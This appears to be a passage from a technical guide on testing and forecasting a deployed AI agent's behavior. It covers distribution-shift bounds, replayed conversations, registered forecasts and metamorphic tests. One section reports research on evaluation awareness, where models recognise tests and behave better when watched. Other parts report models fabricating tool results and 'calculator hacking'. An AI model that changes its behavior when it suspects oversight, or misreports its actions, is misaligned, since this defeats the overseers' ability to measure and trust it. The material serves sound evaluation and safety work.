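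An agent's earlier actions also become part of its input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its past errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the effect, but older turns did not matter in that task. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect also occurs in larger models but disappears when models reason before they answer. R1's actions can also change the requests it receives. If it pays every claim for a broken kettle without asking for a photo, customers may notice, and more of them will report broken kettles.

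Attackers choose the requests that R1 handles worst, so no sample of past requests represents the ones they will send. The shop has to search for such requests itself. Test results also go out of date when the shop changes the model or its instructions, even if the customers stay the same.

### What the domain-adaptation bound says

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem when they train a spam filter on one group's email and use it on another's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse the filter can do. In the terms used here, it is

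deployment error ≤ test error + d + c

The term d is twice the largest difference between any set of inputs' share of the tests and its share of deployment. The term c is how often the correct answer to the same input differs between the tests and deployment. An agent can do worse in deployment because inputs it handles badly become more common or because the correct answers change, and d and c limit these effects, respectively.

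In the earlier example, a tenth of live requests were in pounds and almost none of the test requests were, so d is about 0.2. With perfect test results and an unchanged policy, the bound allows an error rate of up to 20% in deployment. (Half of d would be enough for this theorem, and would give 10%, exactly the rate at which the agent that ignores currencies fails.)

The shop cannot learn c from test data alone. Suppose it accepts later returns in December but still grades its tests by the old policy. For some requests, a refusal would be graded as correct in the tests even though the customer should now get a refund, and the shop would discover this only by having someone judge live cases.

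Estimating d is also hard, because it covers every conceivable set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences that a chosen family of classifiers can detect. An assessor mixes test inputs with deployment inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If it mistakes a share e₁ of the test inputs for deployment and a share e₂ of the deployment inputs for tests, the estimated difference is

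2(1 − e₁ − e₂)

A classifier that can only guess gets half of each wrong, which gives 0, and a perfect classifier gives 2. The assessor can calculate this value without knowing the correct decision on any request. But the bound still has a third term, which is now the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the family could achieve on both kinds of data. Estimating that term requires judged cases from deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later bounds that also limit deployment error by adding a measure of difference to test error.

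The bound supports a conclusion about deployment only if all its terms are small, and for Claim 2 they would have to total less than 0.1%. The version with classifiers can't meet that limit because it includes an allowance for sampling error. With 100,000 requests from each side and a fairly simple family of classifiers (VC dimension, a measure of complexity, of 10), this allowance alone is about 20 percentage points. A large difference also doesn't prove that R1 will fail, since R1 may handle the new requests well. For the shop, the bound is mainly a reminder to check separately whether the requests have changed and whether the correct answers have changed.

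If the tests contain the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions, the shop can reweight the results to match live requests. Suppose gift-card orders are 10% of the tests but 30% of live requests, and R1 breaks the policy on 0.3% of gift-card orders and 0.05% of other orders. The test average of 0.075% satisfies Claim 2, but reweighting raises it to 0.125%, which is too high. Reweighting can't show how often R1 breaks the policy on orders in pounds if the tests contain none.

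### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

A customer called Test User, or a request that touches every clause of the policy, may reveal to R1 that no real money is involved. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. It undermines the assumption that tested requests represent later ones, because signs of a test are part of the input. In Srivastava's bound, the trigger could be that the input looks like real use. The trigger would then be absent from every test input and present in every live one, so ε = 0 and δ = 1, and the bound would be L/4 however many tests the shop runs.

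Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose running the same tasks in test-like and deployment-like settings. The differential is the rate of a behavior in the test-like settings minus its rate in the deployment-like ones. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the safety limit of 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in deployment. They also prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal the differential. For example, one agent might break the policy once in 1,000 requests in either setting, while another never breaks it in test-like settings but breaks it twice in 1,000 requests in deployment-like ones. With equal numbers of runs in each setting, both agents would have the same average.

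There is evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game in which agents can pay to avoid killing animals. When the instructions described the game as an evaluation, the rate at which one model, Sonnet, killed animals fell from 19% to 10%. When the instructions added that the treatment of animals would be scored, the rate fell below 1% for both models in the experiment. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias that the researchers were measuring. Both experiments told the models about the test, so they do not show how often a model recognizes a test without being told, or changes its behavior because it suspects one. In *HarvestBench*, models that called the task a game or simulation were no more or less likely to spare the animals.

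### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to estimate how often a model recognizes that it is being tested is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This probably underestimates the rate, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. This gives something closer to an upper limit, because a model may be able to identify a test when asked but never consider the question otherwise.

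*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. That study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

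Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest. They also found two flaws in earlier methods. A question that reveals one model's awareness may hardly work on another. The scores also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts, since every judge found transcripts written by Claude models more lifelike. An assessor could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for a difference between tests and real use.

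An agent can recognize a test from the task or from its surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two by re-creating their institute's everyday coding sessions in a simulator. Most models did no better than chance at telling the copies from the originals, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models judged it more test-like than real use. Similarly, a shop testing its agent can make an ordinary refund request look real more easily than an elaborate attempt at fraud.

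Newer models are better at telling simulated audits from real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models one transcript from a simulated safety audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%. When a copy of the model under test criticized each simulated message and the simulator revised it, the rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. Even when the researchers re-created real coding tasks, neither of their two methods got the rate above 20% with either Claude model.

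Telling a model that it is in deployment isn't enough to make a test resemble deployment. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being evaluated. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the estimates by 13 to 27 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's runs on ordinary tests of coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming with its real conversations with ChatGPT users. Separate copies of the model judged whether each one was an evaluation. They labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The mislabeled real conversations came mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help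 with schoolwork.

The model's reasoning also differed between tests and deployment. In 0.12% of real conversations, it considered how someone might be overseeing or grading the model, compared with 62% to 76% of runs in the tests for cheating and scheming. Finding no cheating or scheming in those tests is therefore weak evidence that the model won't cheat or scheme in deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

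Williams and colleagues also tried a method that avoids most of these clues. Instead of inventing test prompts, they replay conversations that people have already had with an older model:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, after removing identifying details. Keep everything up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
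3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the estimate for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare.

The last step turns the estimate into a forecast that can be proved wrong. Across three releases, these forecasts were fairly close to the real rates, though some missed by a lot.

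Replayed conversations passed for real ones much more often than ordinary tests did. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The rates at which it remarked on being tested or thought about oversight were also within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, while a new model would be continuing another model's. Li and colleagues found that signs of the original author remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages, so a new model might notice more signs that a conversation was replayed.

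At the shop, an assessor could test R1 by replaying last month's customer requests with the order records from that time and a payment tool that moves no money. If staff handled those requests, the earlier replies in each conversation would be theirs. R1 might have asked the customer different questions and received different answers.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

Replay is harder when an agent uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an untested model make them on live systems would be risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

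To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a third model two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the third model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the date of the session, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

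The result shows that this discriminator could no longer detect a difference, but a stronger one might. The discriminator and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same weaknesses. The original session is also less useful when a new model makes different tool calls, because the session contains no responses to those calls. R1's tools are simpler, and the shop may be able to run real copies of them instead of having a model imitate them.

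Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three newer models. The estimated rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates are useful for a rough ranking but too imprecise for a limit like the one in Claim 2. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so the collection may be a worse guide to other companies' products, and it provides little evidence about agents that use tools.

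### What replay leaves out

In the main experiments, the candidate model wrote only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns, but that result was preliminary and came from chat. If R1 goes wrong by misreading a date at its second step and paying at its sixth, the test has to let it run to the end to catch the failure.

Williams and colleagues also filtered the traffic, leaving out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A shop that dropped every request with an attachment would lose most of the photos of broken kettles and might never see how R1 handles them.

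Old conversations cannot show how people will use a tool that did not exist at the time. If the shop lets R1 issue store credit next month, no past conversation will include a customer trying to exchange that credit for cash. Tests based on old conversations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which for the shop would be once in two months.

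### Checks an assessor can run

An assessor can start with the classifier, using 2,000 test requests and 2,000 live ones. She removes labels, such as the date, that would reveal which set a request came from, then trains the classifier on half of the requests and tests it on the rest. Guessing would score above 53% less than once in 200 attempts, so a higher score indicates that the two sets differ. She then looks for the features the classifier relied on, such as currency or message length, and checks whether R1 makes more mistakes on requests that have them. The classifier needs the order records and R1's memory as well as the messages, or it will miss differences in the records and memory.

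To find out whether signs of a test affect R1, she can run the same 2,000 requests twice in the same simulator, once with realistic names and order histories and once with obvious test accounts. The version must be hidden from the grader. Violations are too rare for this comparison, so she should compare common actions. If R1 refers 6% of requests to staff in the realistic version and 9% in the other, the signs of a test are changing its decisions, because chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points. If she finds no gap, R1 may have recognized both versions as tests. To check, she should also show the model pairs of simulated and real transcripts and ask which is real. If it is right in more than about 58% of 200 pairs, it can still tell the simulator from real use.

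Once R1 or an earlier agent is in service, the assessor can replay that agent's recent traffic in the simulated environment, using the same version of the agent, and compare the results with the live records. Because the requests and the model are identical, a difference larger than chance would explain suggests a problem with the simulated environment. In the shop's case, the problem might be a simulated courier that always answers. Williams and colleagues ran this check on GPT-5.4 and traced their largest errors to the environment rather than to changes in what users asked.

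If a language model plays the customers, real people who write in different ways should repeat a smaller set of the tests, including some hard cases. If the agent succeeds 78% of the time with simulated customers and 64% with people on the same tasks, the simulated customers are too easy, and the shop should base its claim on the results with people.

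## Register forecasts and score them after release

Even if the shop matches its tests closely to real use, it finds out whether the match was good enough only when R1 starts handling real requests. The first month of use can test all the work done before release, provided that someone wrote down forecasts for that month beforehand.

### Why the date of a forecast matters

Suppose R1 passes 8% of the first month's requests to staff, and an analyst then finds a formula that gives 8% from the test results. Her formula may be right, but she may have tried many others first. If a useless formula has a 10% chance of coming close enough by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A single forecast recorded before release has only a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. If a sound method always succeeds, a successful forecast multiplies the odds that the method is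 sound by 10, while a fit found after trying 20 formulas multiplies them by about 1.1.

A *registered forecast* is recorded with its scoring rule before anyone sees the outcomes. An analyst at the shop can choose which requests to include, how to weight them and how strictly to grade, and registering the forecast shows that nobody made those choices to suit the answer. When there are no such choices to make, the order of events may not matter. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and physicists still counted it as strong evidence for his theory because the theory had no number that he could have adjusted to fit.

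The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down a number for each quantity, the version of the agent and the period the forecast covers. In their study of OpenAI's models, Williams and colleagues fixed the period from the 7th to the 21st day after release.
2. Freeze the grader, and use the same one for the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all violations in both, the ratio of forecast to outcome is still right, although neither number is the true rate.
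3. Choose a baseline and a scoring rule, and state which equipment faults would justify discarding a run.
4. Put a dated copy where the forecasters cannot change it, such as a public registry.
5. Release the agent, measure the outcomes, score every forecast by the same rule, and publish the misses along with the hits.

Acting on a forecast or on early results can also change the outcome being forecast. If the staffing manager sees in the second week that R1 is passing 10% of requests to her team, an engineer may edit R1's instructions to lower the share, and the month's results will no longer test the forecast. If a forecast is so unfavorable that the company doesn't release the agent, there will be no outcome to score it against, so published scores come only from agents whose forecasts someone found acceptable.

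OpenAI published a forecast in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). From replayed conversations, it estimated that its grader would flag about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns as possible harassment. The estimate leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so a lower rate in the finished product would not refute it. Testing it requires measuring the model's output before those safeguards act, and outsiders do not have the conversations. Even if the estimate proves accurate, it will be little evidence that the method works better than assuming the rate stays the same, because Williams and colleagues measured a similar rate, 0.063%, for the previous model, GPT-5.4.

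### Scoring Claim 4

Suppose the operations team registers its forecast of 6%, and the first month's share is 8%. Let f be the forecast probability that R1 passes a request to staff, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Besides the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², two common scores are

log loss = −average of [o ln f + (1 − o) ln(1 − f)]

multiplicative error = forecast share / actual share, or the inverse if that is larger

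Lower is better for all three, and a perfect multiplicative error is 1. The Brier score and log loss are *proper* scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The simplest baseline is "no change". If the shop's previous agent passed 7.5% of requests to staff, anyone could have forecast 7.5% without running a single test:

| Forecast for every request | Multiplicative error | Brier score | Log loss |
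|---|---|---|---|
| Operations team, 6% | 1.33 | 0.07400 | 0.2820 |
| No change, 7.5% | 1.07 | 0.07363 | 0.2789 |
| The actual share, 8% | 1.00 | 0.07360 | 0.2788 |

Claim 4 holds, because 1.33 is within the factor of 1.5 it allows. But the team's forecast does worse than "no change" on every score, so the month's results give the managers no reason to trust the team's method when they next replace the agent. A method has the most room to beat the "no change" baseline when something changes.

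The choice of score matters more for rare events. If a forecaster expects 1 policy violation in 100,000 requests and the true number is 20, her Brier score is only 0.02% worse than a perfect forecast's, because squaring the difference between two tiny probabilities makes it even smaller. Her log loss is about 21% worse, and her multiplicative error is 20. If she had forecast zero, one violation would have made her log loss infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this by converting K cases in N conversations to a forecast of (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is never zero.

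Log loss also gives more weight to common behavior than multiplicative error does. An increase from 1 to 2 cases in 100,000 and an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 both double the rate, but failing to predict the second adds about a thousand times as much log loss. A shop that cares about the total number of bad decisions should prefer log loss, and one that fears a rare kind of fraud may prefer multiplicative error. Either shop has to choose before the results arrive, because a different forecast can score best under each measure.

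### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used their replay method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. After release, they applied the same graders to about 700,000 real conversations. They registered three hypotheses:

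- H1: the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate stays where it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2.
- H2: the forecasts are more accurate than estimates from "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This baseline exists for nine kinds of disallowed content.
- H3: no new kind of misbehavior appears in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

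The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts with the same hypotheses and scoring rule. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered and does not mention the April update.

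Log loss decided H1 and H2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the simulation if it were no better than the baseline:

| Version of the analysis | H1, against "no change" | H2, against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected baselines, outcomes seen | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

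H1 failed. The simulation had a lower log loss than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but a higher average log loss, because two large misses outweighed its best forecast. In that forecast, it predicted that the model would lie about its tools in 198 of every 100,000 responses, and the actual rate rose from 65 to 207. But it forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts when there were 322, while "no change" would have given 268. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched.

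The fabricated-facts category alone determines whether the simulation beats "no change" on average. One of the two mistakes was in this category, where someone had copied the previous model's rate as 74 instead of 268. This made "no change" look much worse than it was. With the rate corrected, the simulation did worse than "no change" on average for GPT-5.4, which refutes the claim that it did better. The p-value of 0.66 does not show that it would also do worse on other releases.

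The evidence for H2 is better but still limited. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign a winner to each while keeping the sizes of the differences fixed. Of these, 24 favor the simulation at least as much as the real result did, which gives a p-value of 24/512 = 0.0469. Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts they made before release did not beat either baseline at the usual 5% level.

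The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, so H3 survived. The threshold comes from a calculation like the zero-failure bound. A behavior with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and fewer than 10 times only 0.5% of the time. With up to ten such behaviors, the total risk of missing one is at most 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit finds every new behavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is a single past case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

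OpenAI has since tested a different monitor, which watches its internal coding agents. Each test removed the description of one kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least severity 2 out of 4, but it rated fewer than half of them severity 3, the level that people mainly review. If the ChatGPT audit has a similar weakness, H3 could be false without anyone noticing.

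### Other ways to read the same forecasts

The study's most favorable results are for predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. Across three releases, the simulation got this right in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where challenging prompts were available for comparison, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they drew no bad answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7.

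The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviors are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the order roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". Eleven of the simulation's 20 forecasts were within the factor of 1.5 that Claim 4 allows, compared with 9 for "no change".

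The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors the simulation, because choosing the categories that changed also chooses those where "no change" did badly, and nobody can make that choice before release. Still, a company mainly needs a forecast to warn it when something is about to get worse, which "no change" can never do.

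The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. "No change" would have predicted 11. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. Let F be the forecast, A the actual rate and R the rate in this second replay. Then

F/A = (F/R) × (R/A)

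The first ratio shows the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones, and the second shows the effect of the simulated environment. If the shop forecast 6%, measured 8% and got 5% from a replay of the first month's requests, the ratios would be 1.2 and 0.625. The old conversations made the forecast too high and the simulator made it too low, so the errors partly cancelled.

The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. A forecast for a later release can test that explanation.

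They also found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. A team that registers a forecast for the first month after release should therefore not treat a correct forecast as evidence about later months.

### A registered prediction that failed twice

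Some registered predictions are about how a system will fail rather than how often. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement where saboteurs cut the supports at night and a tribunal later has to explain the mine's collapse. The tribunal can identify the sabotage, blame an innocent party or leave the case unexplained. The inhabitants are simple deterministic programs, not language models.

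The central prediction was that as evidence got worse, the system would become less decisive before it became less correct. The tribunal should first leave more cases unexplained, and only later make more false accusations. Two experiments damaged the evidence in different ways, with these results in 102 cases:

| Evidence available | Correct | Unexplained | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 70 | 28 | 4 |
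| No record of whether an alarm was sudden | 35 | 28 | 39 |
| Inhabitants' beliefs hidden from the tribunal | 75 | 27 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the tribunal became much less accurate but no less decisive. In the second, its verdicts improved and it was still no less decisive. Either result would have been easy to explain afterwards, since bad records mislead people and gossip does harm. Because the prediction was already registered, Marsden and colleagues had to report that both experiments refuted it.

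The predicted pattern did appear in a third experiment, where the physical evidence was harder to read, but only when the tribunal could not see the inhabitants' beliefs. Unexplained cases then rose from 27 to 102, with no false accusations. Marsden and colleagues have since added that condition to their prediction, so it is now a new claim and needs a new test.

They did run such a test on a related idea, that beliefs would help the tribunal if they included a truthful eyewitness account. They registered two criteria in advance: the average effect had to be positive, and at least 6 of 11 simulated histories had to improve. Nine histories improved. The study covers only one invented world, so it gives the shop little evidence about R1.

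### Forecasting a single case

The shop can forecast the monthly total correctly without knowing which requests R1 will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of forecaster for single cases: a person, the system itself, and an *assessor*, a separate model that learns from records of past successes and failures. The assessor only estimates whether the result will be acceptable, which is usually easier than predicting what the system will do. The shop could let R1 decide only the requests for which the assessor gives at least a 99% chance of a correct decision, and send the rest to staff. An agent with many faults can be useful under this rule if the assessor is good.

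In one of their examples, four versions of GPT-3 converted data from one format to another. For the largest, which succeeded 69% of the time, the assessor's Brier score was 0.125, while a constant forecast of 69% would have scored about 0.21. The model's own confidence did better still, at 0.096, but getting it requires running the model. Across the four versions, refusing every task that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

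Agents estimate their own chances of success less accurately on harder tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three models. They then asked other copies of each model to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work. Copies that saw the finished code gave average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. For the second agent, a constant forecast of 77% would get a Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for a constant forecast of 22%.

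Seeing more of the work did not clearly improve the estimates. Those made before the agent started separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave better calibration.

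### What stated confidence can show

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each run how confident they were that they had succeeded. This was part of a larger study of reliability, which covered 15 models, two benchmarks and twelve metrics. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web. The other was τ-bench, from which they used 26 airline customer-service tasks.

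Three of the twelve metrics concern these answers. *Calibration* compares the average confidence in a group of runs with the share that succeeded. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The third metric is based on the Brier score, which reflects both. Suppose R1's stated confidence is 90% after every request, and it is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the bad decisions, and its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

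Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The better calibration may partly reflect higher success rates. An agent that always reports 80% confidence becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises from 40% to 80%, even if it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The same effect could help explain why Kaddour and colleagues, who chose tasks that agents usually fail, found such large overconfidence.

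Faulty grading also distorts the measurement. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. On the full set, agents looked less calibrated because an agent that confidently solves a task gets no credit if the answer key is wrong.

Good scores on these metrics would fall well short of showing that the agent's behavior is predictable. The agent states its confidence only after it has acted, when the $900 may already have left the shop's account. That confidence also covers only overall success, not which rule the agent might break or how much money it might pay. For Claim 1, the shop needs a forecast of one particular action before it happens.

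### Hard tasks and bad runs

A separate predictor can score well by recognizing hard tasks, or even just strong agents. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They scored predictors by AUROC, the same kind of measure as discrimination. A predictor that used each agent's ability but gave every task the same difficulty scored 0.715. Their best real predictor used only information available before a run. Its ranking of tasks had a correlation of 0.40 with their measured difficulty when it was trained on similar tasks, and 0.23 on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. A shop should expect a similar drop when it applies an assessor to a new kind of request.

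*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent tried each task ten times, solving the first task in nine runs and the second in one. Suppose a predictor assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and a 90% risk to every run of the second. It scores 0.90 over all 20 runs without examining any individual run, but within either task it does no better than chance.

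The same thing happens on a large scale. In the collections studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored up to 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within a task. Early in a run, monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, although they improved later. Stopping doubtful runs early became worthwhile only when the within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

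An assessor can therefore help the shop decide which requests to give to R1, even if it cannot detect when R1 is about to go wrong. If a vendor claims that its monitor can, the shop should run some difficult requests ten times each and check whether the monitor separates good runs from bad runs of the same request. The shop should register the score it requires before seeing the results.

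## Search for counterexamples and judge what a failed search shows

Testers can look for a request that breaks one of the claims instead of waiting for customers to reveal R1's faults. If they start where they think R1 is weakest, they may find failures that a random sample would miss. Suppose R1 pays more than $200 without approval when the customer has closed the card she paid with and R1's memory holds a note about an earlier exception. If 1% of requests have the first feature and 2% the second, independently of each other, about 1 request in 5,000 has both. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 55% chance of containing none of these, but a tester who suspects the combination can write one in a minute.

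If the testers find nothing, R1 may be sound, or they may have searched badly. They need a way to tell which.

### Ways to search

In *property-based testing*, a tester writes down a rule that every run must obey, such as Claim 1, and a program generates requests and checks each run against it. When a run breaks the rule, the program strips details from the request for as long as the failure persists, leaving a short request that contains little besides the cause. Because R1 acts partly at random, the program has to run each shortened request several times before ruling out the failure.

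*Combinatorial testing* tests every combination of values for any small group of features, such as any two. For 20 yes-or-no facts about an order, eight well-chosen requests can include every combination of answers to any two facts, because each request covers 190 pairs at once. If "card closed" and "note in memory" are among the 20 facts, both are true in at least one of the eight requests. These requests could still miss a fault that also depends on a third fact.

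*Fuzzing* starts from ordinary requests and changes them at random. The fuzzer keeps any version that makes the agent do something new, such as a sequence of tool calls that hasn't appeared before, and changes that version further.

People and language models can also read the refund policy, look for gaps in it and adapt to R1's replies. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that look for recurring failures in other agents in production. The shop might start with refund amounts, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tasks.

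### Compare runs when nobody knows the right answer

A program can generate 100,000 requests overnight, but staff can't work out what R1 should have done with each one. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by comparing related runs with each other. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use rules of the form

I(x₁, x₂) ⇒ O(f(x₁), f(x₂))

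Here x₁ and x₂ are inputs, and f(x) is what the system does with x. If the inputs stand in relation I, the outputs must stand in relation O. For Claim 3, I means that x₂ rewords x₁ without changing its facts, and O means that the two decisions are the same. Other rules require the outputs to differ. For example, if R1 pays a $150 refund without asking for approval, it should ask when the tester changes only the amount, to $250.

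Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 of these tests on three models that are now old, and 18% of the tests broke the rule. They checked 967 of the violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was that the software that altered the text had changed it too much or too little, for example by misspelling "capital" as "apitpul".

The shop should therefore check each rewording before giving it to R1. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) assessed whether each reworded prompt kept the original's meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really differed in wording. After this check, 262 prompts remained.

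Testers should vary more than the vocabulary. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) also reordered the facts of a problem, added or cut inessential detail, and moved the problem into an academic or business setting. For the most stable of the seven models tested, answer quality barely changed in 79.6% of cases, but the study used only 19 problems and an automatic similarity score.

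An agent can also be consistently wrong. If R1 refuses every late return, including those the policy allows, rewording a late-return request will never expose the mistake. Cho and colleagues had the correct answers for their original inputs, so they could measure how often metamorphic tests miss wrong answers. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37 of every 100 tests, and the metamorphic test flagged only about 10 of those 37.

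### Test Claim 3 with 1,000 rewordings

Suppose staff reword 1,000 requests, and R1 handles each version twice, for 4,000 runs in all. When the testers compare the first run of each wording, 23 decisions differ, which is 2.3%. Claim 3 allows 1% over and above the changes between identical runs, so the verdict depends on the reruns:

| Decisions that change when R1 reruns the same wording (average of both wordings) | Excess | 95% interval | Claim 3 |
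|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 2.1% | 1.1% to 3.1% | Refuted |
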